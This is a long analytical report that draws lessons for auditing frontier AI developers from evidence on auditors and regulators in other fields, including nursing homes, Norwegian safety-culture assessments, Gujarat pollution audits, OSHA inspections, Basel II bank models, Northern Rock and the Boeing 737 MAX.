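A regulator that rewards auditors for agreeing may discourage the best ones. In one test of a New York inspection method, an inspector noticed poor care by watching staff treat a resident's pressure sore. The instructions said only to read the resident's chart, so the evaluators recorded this as a mistake. An AI auditor who tried an attack outside the agreed test plan could also be marked as making a mistake.

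Agreement between the auditor and the company is even harder to interpret. Soon after an inspection, 410 Australian directors of nursing rated their own nursing homes. Their ratings matched the inspectors' 92% of the time on average, and the total scores correlated at 0.88. Braithwaite and Braithwaite take this as evidence that the ratings were valid. That may be right, but the directors had just been through the inspection, and a home's managers and inspectors could overlook the same medication errors.

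In *Regulating Aged Care*, the same research team later described ritualism, which means complying by going through the approved motions while losing sight of the goal (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007). In one large American city, they visited a nursing home with rodent droppings and a month of missing medication records. Regulators had made the home put goals in its residents' care plans. One resident's goal was to keep food out of a purse three days a week, and another's was to smoke in the bedroom only three days a week.

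The home had complied, in a sense, by setting goals it could hardly fail to meet. The inspectors thought it should probably close, but a lawyer had recently been hard on them in another enforcement case, and they took only weak action. A frontier developer that writes its own safety framework could likewise promise only what it already planned to do, and an auditor checking compliance would find no broken promises.

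### What surveys and interviews reveal about culture

Safety culture is less visible than homelike surroundings. To assess it, an auditor has to work out which values and habits guide people when nobody is checking. The US National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*, a report on offshore oil and gas, describes several ways to assess safety culture and says there is no agreed best one.

Surveys of safety culture are cheap, produce numbers and can be anonymous, but people interpret the questions differently and may not answer honestly where trust is low. In a short field visit, a team interviews staff, watches them work and reads documents. An ethnographer, who may stay for months, can notice habits that insiders take for granted, but ethnography takes a lot of time and skill. An organisation can also examine itself in workshops led by a trained facilitator. The National Academies recommend combining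 methods, and warn that people higher up in a company tend to have a more favourable view of its culture because bad news is slow to reach them.

A Norwegian study shows how much the results of two of these methods can differ. In 2009 the country's rail safety regulator authorised the national rail administration to operate for three years, on condition that it improved its safety management, including its safety culture. The administration hired the consultancy DNV to assess that culture in 2010 and 2011. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2012) reports the findings.

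The researchers sent questionnaires to managers and employees, and about three quarters replied. They also held more than 200 interviews over the two years, each lasting a little over an hour. On the questionnaires, employees gave the organisation high marks for reporting problems. The interviews showed that people reported broken equipment and other organisations' errors but kept quiet about their own mistakes and those of colleagues. They thought it was disloyal to report a colleague, and feared punishment if they reported themselves.

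Managers also gave much higher scores to questions that contained the word "safety" than to questions about safety that did not use the word. When the consultants asked why, a typical answer was that the word set off "our organisational reflexes". In interviews, some people assumed that the railway must be safe because it had so many rules. As the interviewers were finishing the first round, runaway empty freight wagons rolled from a yard in Oslo down to the port and killed three people.

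Rolfsen doesn't mention anyone checking the interviews against independent records, so they may contain errors too. But staff had little reason to invent a habit of hiding mistakes, so this admission is fairly credible.

The second assessment, in 2011, is even more useful for an auditor. Questionnaire scores were higher on nearly every topic, and the number of incident reports had risen sharply, but the consultants concluded that the culture had not changed. Most interviewees struggled to name anything they now did differently. Scores had risen by similar amounts on all topics, even though management had put special effort into one of them, learning from incidents. The increase in reports came mainly from combining several sources in one database.

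There were some signs of progress. After two trains were nearly sent towards each other on a single track, managers looked at the scattered procedures and the control-room equipment as well as the controller's mistake. Employees said that previously the controller would only have been told off. This one account is arguably better evidence about the culture than the higher scores, because it describes how people acted when something went wrong.

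### Surveys taken before an accident

A stricter test of a survey is whether it reveals the weaknesses that later cause an accident. On 28 November 2004 the Norwegian oil company Statoil lost control of a well on Snorre A, a North Sea platform. Pulling out a length of steel casing sucked gas from the reservoir into the well, and the gas escaped through a worn section to the seabed, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak*. None of the roughly 200 people working on the platform was hurt, but the Norwegian regulator called the blowout one of the most serious incidents ever on the country's continental shelf, as Terra Daily (2005) reported.

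The causes listed in Statoil's own account, *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005), resemble cultural faults. Managers had not done enough to welcome objections and critical questions. Reorganisation had left people unsure who was responsible for what, and staff did not understand risky operations well enough.

Workers on Snorre A filled in a safety culture survey in 2003, before the blowout. The safety researcher Antonsen later compared the results with the findings of two investigations into the blowout. *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) reports that Antonsen found the survey had failed to predict the problems, and that its results were roughly the inverse of what the investigators reported.

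This is evidence against surveys, but the culture may have changed between the two measurements. Statoil had taken over the platform only in January 2003, and in its analysis it attributed part of the trouble to the reorganisation.

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues repeated the comparison with a gap of only a few weeks. In September 2013 they surveyed a Dutch military helicopter squadron. For each of 28 items, respondents chose which of five descriptions of working life, presented in random order, best fitted their squadron. The descriptions matched five levels of safety culture, from "pathological" to "generative". In October one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing.

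On most topics, the respondents had described a more mature culture than the accident investigators did. For example, 73% said watching one another for signs of stress or fatigue was a basic part of the job. But before the accident, a disagreement with the marshaller directing them to a parking space had distracted and irritated the crew, and they did nothing about it. The co-pilot saw the light post and decided not to mention it.

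The researchers conclude that the survey had limited predictive value and even predicted the opposite of what happened. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second is too strong, because only 31 of the squadron's 76 members replied and the researchers themselves assigned a culture level to each of the investigators' findings. The survey also gave at least one useful warning. When asked what happened after someone wrote a safety report, the largest group, 39%, chose the worst description, that nothing changed. The investigators found that a helicopter from the organisation had hit a container in a similar accident three years earlier.

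Studying only organisations that have had an accident can also make an informative survey look useless. Suppose that 100 squadrons score well on a survey and each has a 2% chance of an accident each year, while 20 squadrons score badly and each has a 6% chance. A bad score then triples the risk, yet the squadrons with good scores will have two accidents a year on average, and those with bad scores only 1.2. A researcher who looked only at squadrons that had accidents would therefore find mostly good scores.

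To test properly whether safety culture predicts accidents, researchers have to follow many organisations, including those that stay safe. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues review one study that linked workers' views of safety to the number of minor injuries. Severe accidents may follow a different pattern. In its 2017 survey of offshore workers, the Norwegian petroleum regulator, Havtil, found that ratings of safety culture had worsened and serious injuries had increased, while its indicators of major-accident risk had improved (*RNNP*). It had to carry out interviews to find out why.

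That evidence covers only one year in one industry. But if culture surveys are more informative about everyday injuries than about disasters, they will be least useful for the risks that AI safety frameworks are meant to control.

### What happened when Norway made culture a legal duty

Norway has required oil companies to promote a sound health, safety and environment culture since 2001. In *‘Culture’ as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik (2015) analysed the regulator's documents and interviewed six of its staff to study how it used this rule. The rule did not define culture. The interviews suggest this was deliberate, because officials hoped companies would think the idea through for themselves.

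The regulator had wanted companies to look at management and working conditions, and was surprised when many instead introduced programmes to make individual workers follow procedures.

The way the regulator judged culture may have encouraged this. In November 2002 a worker on an offshore installation was crushed between two containers and died. Investigators found that staff often broke procedures together, and that managers knew and had done nothing. They inferred that the culture was poor and declared that the company had breached the culture rule.

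Bye and colleagues point out that inferring a poor safety culture from rule-breaking is invalid. Even if a poor culture always led people to break rules, people could also break them for other reasons, such as procedures that nobody could follow in practice. The argument also risks being circular if rule-breaking is both the evidence of a poor culture and what that culture is used to explain.

The early reports that blamed culture attracted a lot of press coverage. One company's share price fell, and trade unions thought the regulator had insulted their members. The regulator then became very cautious about using the culture rule. Investigators considered it in three later cases but wrote mostly about specific failings, such as poor planning or weak risk assessment. Some officials said companies found these easier to understand and act on.

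Statoil's later history suggests that a company can also misjudge its own culture. After the Snorre A blowout, the company reviewed other parts of its organisation and reported no similar weaknesses. In 2010, after another near-disaster on a Norwegian platform, the regulator ordered Statoil to explain why it had not learned from Snorre A, according to *Damning report on handling of near disaster on Norwegian oil platform* (2010) by the environmental group Bellona.

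### Auditing culture at an AI developer

The Norwegian experience suggests that anyone auditing an AI developer's safety culture should look for specific habits rather than give it a single grade. The table's first column draws on topics in DNV's rail assessment and on the Norwegian regulator's later guidance. The other two columns apply them to an AI company.

| Sign of a good culture | Evidence an auditor could collect | How a company could stage it |
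|---|---|---|
| Leaders give safety real weight | Messages and minutes from recent release decisions; staff and computing power assigned to safety work | Speeches, all-staff emails and minutes written with the auditor in mind |
| People deal openly with conflicts between safety and other goals | Cases in which a worrying test result threatened a launch date | Presenting one short delay that cost the company nothing |
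| Staff report mistakes, including their own | Original incident reports, sorted by who made the error; private interviews about errors that nobody reported | Filing many trivial reports, or merging databases to raise the total |
| The company learns from incidents | An incident from a year ago, followed through to see whether the fix is still in place | Marking every action as complete without testing whether it worked |
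| Staff can challenge decisions | Written objections, the replies to them, and interviews with the people who objected, including former staff | Inviting criticism of minor matters and choosing contented staff for interview |
| People can follow the procedures they have | Direct observation of staff as they test a model, compared with the written procedure | Rehearsing the one test that the auditor will watch |
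| Rewards support careful work | Records of promotions and bonuses | Adding a safety question to the appraisal form and ignoring the answers |

The auditor can make most of this staging harder by choosing the cases and the interviewees. Asking for examples also helps, because an engineer can easily agree that colleagues feel free to raise concerns but will find it harder to invent a convincing account of the last time someone did. Survey questions should describe a situation and leave out the word "safety". The auditor should also compare senior managers' answers with those of the people who run the tests, since a large gap could mean that bad news is not reaching the managers.

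An embedded assessor could do something closer to ethnography. A company would find it much harder to keep up a performance for six months than to rehearse for a week-long visit. The assessor might see what happens when a test fails the day before a release, which few questionnaires could capture. But someone who works alongside the same people for months may start to share their assumptions, so it would be sensible to rotate assessors periodically.

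Confidentiality is harder to protect at an AI company than at a railway. If only six people test models for dangerous biological knowledge, their managers may be able to guess who complained. The auditor may have to combine several teams' answers, which protects the staff but can hide a problem in one team. Staff who own shares also have a financial reason to keep quiet about problems, especially if they expect the auditor to publish a grade.

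The rail consultants had unusually good conditions for candour. The head of the organisation had commissioned the work and strongly supported it, and Rolfsen says the staff were very open. An auditor whose report could lead to a fine should expect less openness. One option is to separate assessing culture from imposing penalties, so that a penalty follows only from specific conduct, such as hiding a failed test, and never from what employees say about the culture in general.

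Regulators could also copy the Australian reliability study at little cost. A second assessor could examine the same evidence during a developer's audit and rate the same signs without talking to the first. The results would be rough because there are so few developers, but the reasons for each disagreement would still be useful. If the assessors had seen different evidence, they would need more time or better access. If they had interpreted the same evidence differently, the standard would need more discussion.

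## Experiments and statistics on auditors and self-assessed risk

Two auditors who depend on the same client for work may well agree on a flattering answer, so their agreement doesn't show that either is telling the truth. To find out, researchers have to take their own measurements of what was audited. They did this for factory pollution in India and found widespread false reporting, as well as a way to prevent most of it.

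### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to send the state's pollution regulator an annual audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, samples the air and water, and reports the results. The scheme has safeguards that would look reasonable in an AI law. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who file false reports can lose their certificates.

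Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a random half of the plants, they changed four things:

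- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

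The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of these plants, without telling the auditors.

The auditors hired by plants reported that only 7% of airborne particle readings exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges reported that 59% did. 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

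Across all pollutants, 29% of readings at these plants falsely showed compliance. The new arrangements cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. Better incentives therefore made existing auditors more honest, and the result does not depend on better auditors joining the scheme.

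These results also give the auditors' catch rate. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the researchers' estimates, assuming that auditors never reported a violation where there was none.

| | Plant hires the auditor | Random assignment, central payment, re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
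| Share of violations that auditors caught | 35% | 86% |
| Share of clean readings that were wrong | 34% | 8% |

The plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

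The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over. Plants changed their conduct in response to honest reports mainly where a severe penalty was likely. An AI regulator that commissioned excellent audits but did not act on them should probably expect little change.

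The researchers could not separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not randomised its timing. They also warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors.

Random assignment would be harder with frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had more than 30 audit firms and hundreds of fairly similar plants. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is costly. AI auditing also raises the question of who should pay the auditors, and other industries have more experience with this.

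The re-checks would be easier to apply to AI models. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model and compare the scores. This would show whether a reported score of 48% on a set of biology questions was accurate, but not whether 60% was a sensible threshold for withholding the model.

### Which private auditors report more violations

Many multinational companies use auditors to check conditions at their suppliers' factories. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit or when an individual auditor had visited the factory before. All-male teams and teams with less training or experience also reported fewer.

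These are correlations, and a short list of violations can mean either a lenient auditor or a good factory. An auditor might find fewer violations on a second visit because the factory fixed the problems from the first. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may also differ from those that don't. The result on payment is still fairly convincing because it agrees with the experiment in Gujarat.

The result on training is more relevant to the capability gap. If inexperienced teams find less, a developer audited by people who are new to AI could get a cleaner report than one audited by experts. A regulator comparing the two reports would need to know who wrote them.

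The result on repeat visits supports rotating embedded assessors, but a newcomer has to spend months learning what the previous assessor knew. Keeping a core team and replacing one or two members at a time might be a reasonable compromise. Auditors with better working conditions also tend to do more honest and thorough audits, according to research summarised in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Auditor Working Conditions Limit Supply Chain Transparency*.

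### Random safety inspections

Firms do not pay government inspectors, so the question about them is instead whether their visits make anyone safer. Simple comparisons are misleading because inspectors often go to workplaces that have just had an accident, and injury rates tend to fall after a bad spell whether or not an inspector comes.

Between 1996 and 2006, California avoided this problem by choosing some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced annual injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The improvement lasted for at least five years.

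The researchers found no harm to employment, pay or sales, though their estimate for sales was compatible with anything from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise.

The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than the firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often tell firms to keep fuller logs, so a successful inspection can make recorded injuries go up. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after OSHA, the federal safety regulator, fined a few of them for poor records. An AI regulator that judged its audits by the number of incidents developers reported could wrongly conclude that good audits were doing damage.

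A larger federal study found a weaker result at first. OSHA used a lottery to choose which of the most hazardous workplaces to inspect, and the study covered 13,251 of these workplaces between 2001 and 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that inspected workplaces had 4% fewer serious injuries in the year of inspection and the next three. The result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

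Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, later estimated the reduction at 9% over five years, or 2.4 serious injuries per inspection. The researchers had fixed the method behind the 4% estimate in advance, which makes it more credible. But it probably understates the effect, because within three years OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces that the lottery had not selected. Either reduction looks like good value for an inspection that cost the agency about $3,400.

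Johnson and colleagues also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by visiting the workplaces where a visit would help most. Visiting those with the highest expected number of injuries would have done nearly as well, although Black and Baldwin's imaginary firms, Scatterco and Millco, show that the two approaches can give very different results. These estimates required injury records from thousands of workplaces, and an AI regulator has no similar records for catastrophic risks.

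### Do certified safety systems go with fewer injuries?

Voluntary certificates are harder to evaluate because firms choose whether to seek them. Levine gives the example of an OSHA programme that admits only workplaces with below-average injury rates. If 100 firms with average rates adopt a safety method that does nothing, some will still have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and only those can join. The members will then look safer than their industry and safer than they used to be. A scheme that certified only AI developers with no serious incidents would create the same false impression.

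OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work and the basis for the current standard, ISO 45001. Although it was a management standard, researchers could measure its results by counting injuries.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, linked certificates from 1995 to 2016 to government injury data for American workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%.

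This is good evidence that the certificate is informative to a buyer, because safer firms seek it and seem to improve afterwards, but weaker evidence that certification caused the improvement. A new manager who cared about safety might have both applied for the certificate and replaced the old machinery, and matching firms on past records would not reveal that.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, found better safety and higher profits after certification at 211 listed American manufacturers. The gains were larger where operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. That is mildly encouraging for AI companies, whose operations arguably have both features. But these studies measured injuries, which are common enough to count, and Norway's offshore surveys show that injuries and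 the risk of a major accident can move in opposite directions.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

An outsider took the readings at a factory in Gujarat, but large banks could measure their own risk under Basel II, an international agreement on bank regulation that took effect in 2007. The regulator then used these measurements to decide how much protection the banks needed against losses.

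A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses first. Under the earlier rules, banks sorted loans into broad categories with a fixed capital requirement for each, so a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a safe company as to a risky one. Under the new approach, the bank's own model estimated the probability that a borrower would default within a year. The regulators' formula converted this probability into a risk weight, and the bank needed capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted loans. For an unsecured loan of €100, a bank needed €5.19 of capital if it estimated a default probability of 0.38% and €6.09 if it estimated 0.54%, so a lower estimate saved it money.

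Supervisors had to approve every model. A bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and had to validate it every year after approval. On paper, these rules are much stricter than most AI safety frameworks.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared the risk estimates of 45 German banks with what borrowers did between 2008 and 2012. Supervisors had approved the banks' models one portfolio at a time, so the same bank had some loans for which its estimates determined how much capital it had to hold and others for which they did not yet.

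| | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated risk on loans where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold, and slightly overestimated it on other loans. The recession cannot explain this, since both groups of loans went through it. Differences between borrowers cannot explain it either, because when two banks assessed the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower if it affected the bank's capital requirement. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more for the unsecured part of these loans, if the formula had used actual default rates.

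The interest rates suggest that the banks knew they were underestimating risk. They charged more for the loans they reported as safer, which makes little sense if they believed their own reports. The underestimates were also larger at banks that were short of capital, and for loans where a small change in the estimate saved the most capital.

A more innocent explanation is that the bank with the most optimistic view of a borrower may offer the best terms and win the business, so optimistic errors collect in its books without anyone intending it. Behn and colleagues accept that this could have happened too, but think it fits poorly with the higher interest rates. They do not accuse the banks of outright fraud.

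A competent supervisor could easily have missed the problem. The approved models were somewhat better than the others at ranking borrowers by risk, so a supervisor who tested only the ranking would have been reassured. The bias was worst in new loans. Banks did not suddenly lower their risk estimates for existing loans once a model was approved, which would have been conspicuous. Supervisors also had hundreds of models to check, looked at them one at a time, and did not see the loans' interest rates.

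A frontier developer whose test results can delay a release has a similar reason to be optimistic about risk. An auditor could look for decisions that, like the interest rates, reflect what the company privately believes. For example, if a developer reports that a model poses little danger but forbids most of its staff to use it, the auditor should ask why.

Having supervisors write the models might not have helped much. Behn and colleagues expect that banks would have adapted to those too. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people have a reason to target it. The next agreement, Basel III, keeps internal models but limits how low their estimates can go and how much capital a bank can save by using them. The AI counterpart would be to require minimum safeguards for any model above a certain level of general capability, however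 well it did on the developer's own tests.

### Honest auditors who cannot see the problem

There is strong evidence that auditors and firms distort their reports when they gain from doing so. In Gujarat, changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors removed most of the false reports. None of these studies tested whether an honest auditor can judge a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

The difference strongly affects what reform can achieve. If an auditor notices a fault with probability *k* and reports a noticed fault with probability *h*, the catch rate is *k* × *h*. In Gujarat, anyone with the right equipment could measure the pollution, so *k* could be close to 1 and the reforms acted almost entirely on *h*.

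The catch rates from Gujarat can serve as values of *h* in the earlier example, where 30 of 100 firms are deficient. If auditors notice every fault, raising *h* from 35% to 86% reduces the share of clean reports that are wrong from about 22% to 6%. If they notice only 30% of faults, the same reform reduces it from about 28% to 24%. The reform would still be worth doing, but most deficient developers would continue to pass. The 30% for *k* is invented, and the true value for AI auditors could be higher or lower.

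The researchers also had many outcomes to count. For the safest quarter of the German loans, the banks estimated an average default probability of 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%. With about 59,000 loans in that group, this meant roughly 315 defaults instead of the expected 36, a difference that was easy to detect. With only 100 such loans, the chance of a year without defaults would have been 94% at the banks' estimate and 59% at the actual rate, so a year without defaults would have been weak evidence that the banks were right. Frontier developers are much closer to the 100-loan case, with few outcomes to count.

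An AI regulator could plant faults, measure how many each auditor reports, and base part of the auditor's pay on the result. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical contract, proposed by the economist Rahman, in which an overseer randomly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. An auditor who missed a planted fault would lose as much as one who hid it, so the payment would reward skill as well as honesty. The regulator would have to keep changing the faults, or auditors would learn to search for the planted ones and neglect the rest.

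## Inquiries into failures where the firm knew more than the regulator

Official inquiries are usually the best evidence of how a whole system of oversight missed a disaster, because investigators can often obtain papers that the regulator never saw. The congressional committee that investigated the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, received about 600,000 pages of records from the company, its regulator, airlines and others. Statistics on thousands of inspections or loans can show how often oversight fails, but they cannot explain how it missed a particular disaster.

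The failures below involve banks, aircraft, cars and houses. They differ a good deal in what the standard required, what the regulator saw, what the firm knew, and which part of the capability gap mattered most. In the first case, the regulator already had much of the information it needed.

### Northern Rock

In September 2007 customers of Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, rushed to withdraw their savings. It was the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times, according to the parliamentary inquiry published as the Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* (2008). The bank had relied on wholesale markets, where banks raise money from investors and one another. Retail deposits funded only about 12% of its growth in 2006. When wholesale funding became scarce in 2007, the bank could not replace it, and the government eventually nationalised the bank.

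The Financial Services Authority (FSA) required every firm to take reasonable care to maintain "such systems and controls as are appropriate to its business" (Akinbami, *Is Meta-Regulation all it's cracked up to be?*). Judging which controls are appropriate requires a view of the business itself. But according to Black, the FSA concentrated on whether a bank had the right structures, processes and reporting lines, and did not think it should question the bank's overall strategy. It therefore checked the easily checked parts of the standard and left the directors to judge the rest.

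The FSA's checks were also poor. It had classed Northern Rock as a high-impact firm, which should have meant close attention. (Black calls the bank "relatively low impact", but Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, told members of Parliament that it was high-impact.) The FSA's internal auditors later reviewed its supervision of the bank from January 2005 to August 2007. The table draws on accounts of their findings in *Risk lessons from the FSA* (The CFO, 2008) and *The blame game* (Moore, 2008).

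| What close supervision should have involved | What the internal auditors found |
|---|---|
| "Close and continuous" contact | Eight meetings in more than two and a half years, none of them in 2005; five took place on a single day and two by telephone |
| Supervisors who understood banks | Until February 2007, teams that mainly supervised insurers |
| Attention from senior staff | Three successive heads of department, none of whom met the bank's senior managers |
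| A programme to reduce the firm's risks | None, though every other high-impact firm had one |
| Formal records of key meetings | None |

In February 2006 an FSA panel reviewed the bank and lengthened the gap between its major risk reviews from two years to three. The supervisors' papers for the panel met all of the FSA's requirements, but those requirements did not call for any developed financial analysis, so the panel received no comparison of the bank's funding with that of its competitors. The panel picked out few issues for close supervision, and one was the finance director's coming retirement. The supervisors had complied with an inadequate procedure, much as a developer could comply with an inadequate safety framework.

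Northern Rock's directors and its regulator, the FSA, both knew how the bank was funded. Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock* describes a hearing at which the MP Michael Fallon asked why the FSA had done nothing if it had known for two years that the bank's model was "extreme". Sants answered that nobody could have foreseen such a combination of events, which included a leak about the bank's request for an emergency loan.

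The FSA's allocation of staff therefore mattered more than any gap in its information. It had over 2,000 staff but had permanently assigned only three to Northern Rock, although Sants said that other teams visited regularly. The division responsible was busy with several large takeovers and with preparing for the Basel II rules on banks' internal risk models. An AI regulator could fail in the same way if it employed many specialists but had none free when a developer's risk changed.

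The internal auditors concluded that they could not give assurance that the FSA had applied its risk framework properly to the bank. Because the regulator had not taken notes of the key meetings, they could not tell whether the supervisors' analysis had been sound, a result that an honest audit sometimes has to report.

### Would more supervision have helped?

The FSA's board accepted the criticisms but said it was "by no means the case" that acceptable supervision would have changed the outcome, in a statement reprinted by Mondo Visione as *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves to Enhance Supervision*. This claim suited the board, but the fate of another bank suggests that it may have been at least partly right.

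More meetings with a bank are of limited use if supervisors do not think it is their place to object. Moore compares Northern Rock's handful of meetings with an average of 43 for the five largest retail banks. Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) was almost certainly one of those five, and the government still had to put £45.5 billion of capital into it. RBS held little capital, relied on short-term funding, and joined in buying the Dutch bank ABN AMRO after inadequate checks. Akinbami reports that the FSA left these matters to the bank's board even when RBS was clearly taking excessive risks.

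Akinbami blames the wider method of having firms regulate themselves under supervision. It depends on firms having the will and the competence to control their risks, and the banks were short of both. The competence problem is more troubling for AI. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to improve safety practices. They may be right, but developers can know more than anyone else and still be badly wrong, and a regulator that relies on a developer's risk assessment will repeat the developer's mistakes.

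Ford (2010), in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, argues that the crisis showed the damage done by hands-off regulators, whose attitude would weaken any kind of rule. Principles-based regulation can work if the regulator has enough staff, gets reliable information, examines it independently and stays sceptical of the industry. Ford also suggests firm numerical rules for a few things, such as how much capital a bank must hold, partly because they save the regulator effort.

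The FSA's record partly supports Ford. Before the crisis, the FSA was already enforcing the broad principle that firms must treat customers fairly, and doing so quite aggressively in the retail market. It turned the principle into six outcomes that firms had to show they achieved at every stage, from designing a product to dealing with the buyer after the sale. It also made firms send mystery shoppers to test their own sales staff.

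Some firms offered customer satisfaction surveys as evidence that they were selling suitable products. The FSA rejected this evidence because customers who cannot judge a complicated product may be happy with an unsuitable one. An AI auditor should likewise reject user satisfaction as evidence of safety, because users cannot judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Black points to politics to explain why the FSA did not supervise the big banks this way. London was competing with New York for international banking, while nobody was competing for the business of ordinary British savers, who also had votes. Lord Turner, who chaired the FSA after the crisis, told members of Parliament that all the political pressure had been for a lighter touch. Governments also compete for AI developers, so an AI regulator could face similar pressure even with a good standard and good staff.

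Black even suggests that the FSA may not have been principles-based enough. This is plausible but hard to test, because a defender of principles can always say after a failure that the regulator did not apply them properly. Black's earlier paradoxes allow for this gap between a principle and its use. The fairer conclusion is that Northern Rock is strong evidence against using principles without active supervision, but only weak evidence about how well they work when supervision is active.

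### A new name for the regime

After the crisis the FSA stopped promoting itself as principles-based and called itself an "outcomes-based" regulator. But it had already endorsed "outcomes-focused, more principles-based regulation" in a March 2008 statement, and it kept its 11 main principles in the rulebook.

The FSA changed how it supervised large firms. It increased its supervisory staff by 30%, required a member of its risk division to attend key internal meetings, and began to examine how banks made their money as well as how they organised themselves. Sants said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles", and the FSA began interviewing candidates for the most influential jobs in finance. Between October 2008 and January 2010 it held 332 interviews and rejected 25 people.

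Supervisors were now supposed to judge the likely results of a bank's decisions in advance. This is close to what an adequacy review of a frontier developer would involve. There is little evidence on whether the FSA could do it well, since most of the damage had already happened and the government abolished the FSA in 2013.

In *Paradoxes and failures*, a later article on the crisis, Black found that techniques of this kind could in practice "focus heavily on auditable systems". AI audits could have the same problem, because a developer's committee minutes are much easier to audit than its judgement.

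### The Boeing 737 MAX

At Northern Rock the regulator failed to use what it knew. With the 737 MAX, the manufacturer had important information that the regulator lacked.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8 in March 2017. One flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018 and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Flight control software called MCAS contributed to both crashes. It could push the plane's nose down, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it by mistake.

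The standard required Boeing to show that the aircraft met the FAA's safety regulations, and officially it did. The FAA and Boeing followed the established certification process, according to *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. Checking only whether they had taken the required steps would have revealed little wrong.

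Boeing presented the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, and the inspector general found that FAA guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing models. Similarly, if an AI developer describes a model as an update of an earlier one, an auditor could easily examine the stated changes and miss how they interact with everything else.

The FAA also relied on Boeing's staff through Organization Designation Authorization, a scheme that delegates parts of certification to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf but stay on the company's payroll. The company's engineers know the aircraft best, but the inspector general found that the scheme did not ensure that the employees acting for the FAA were independent enough. The inspector general also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until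 after the first crash.

The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees, World of Aviation reported, and its engineers had to do their own certification work as well as oversight.

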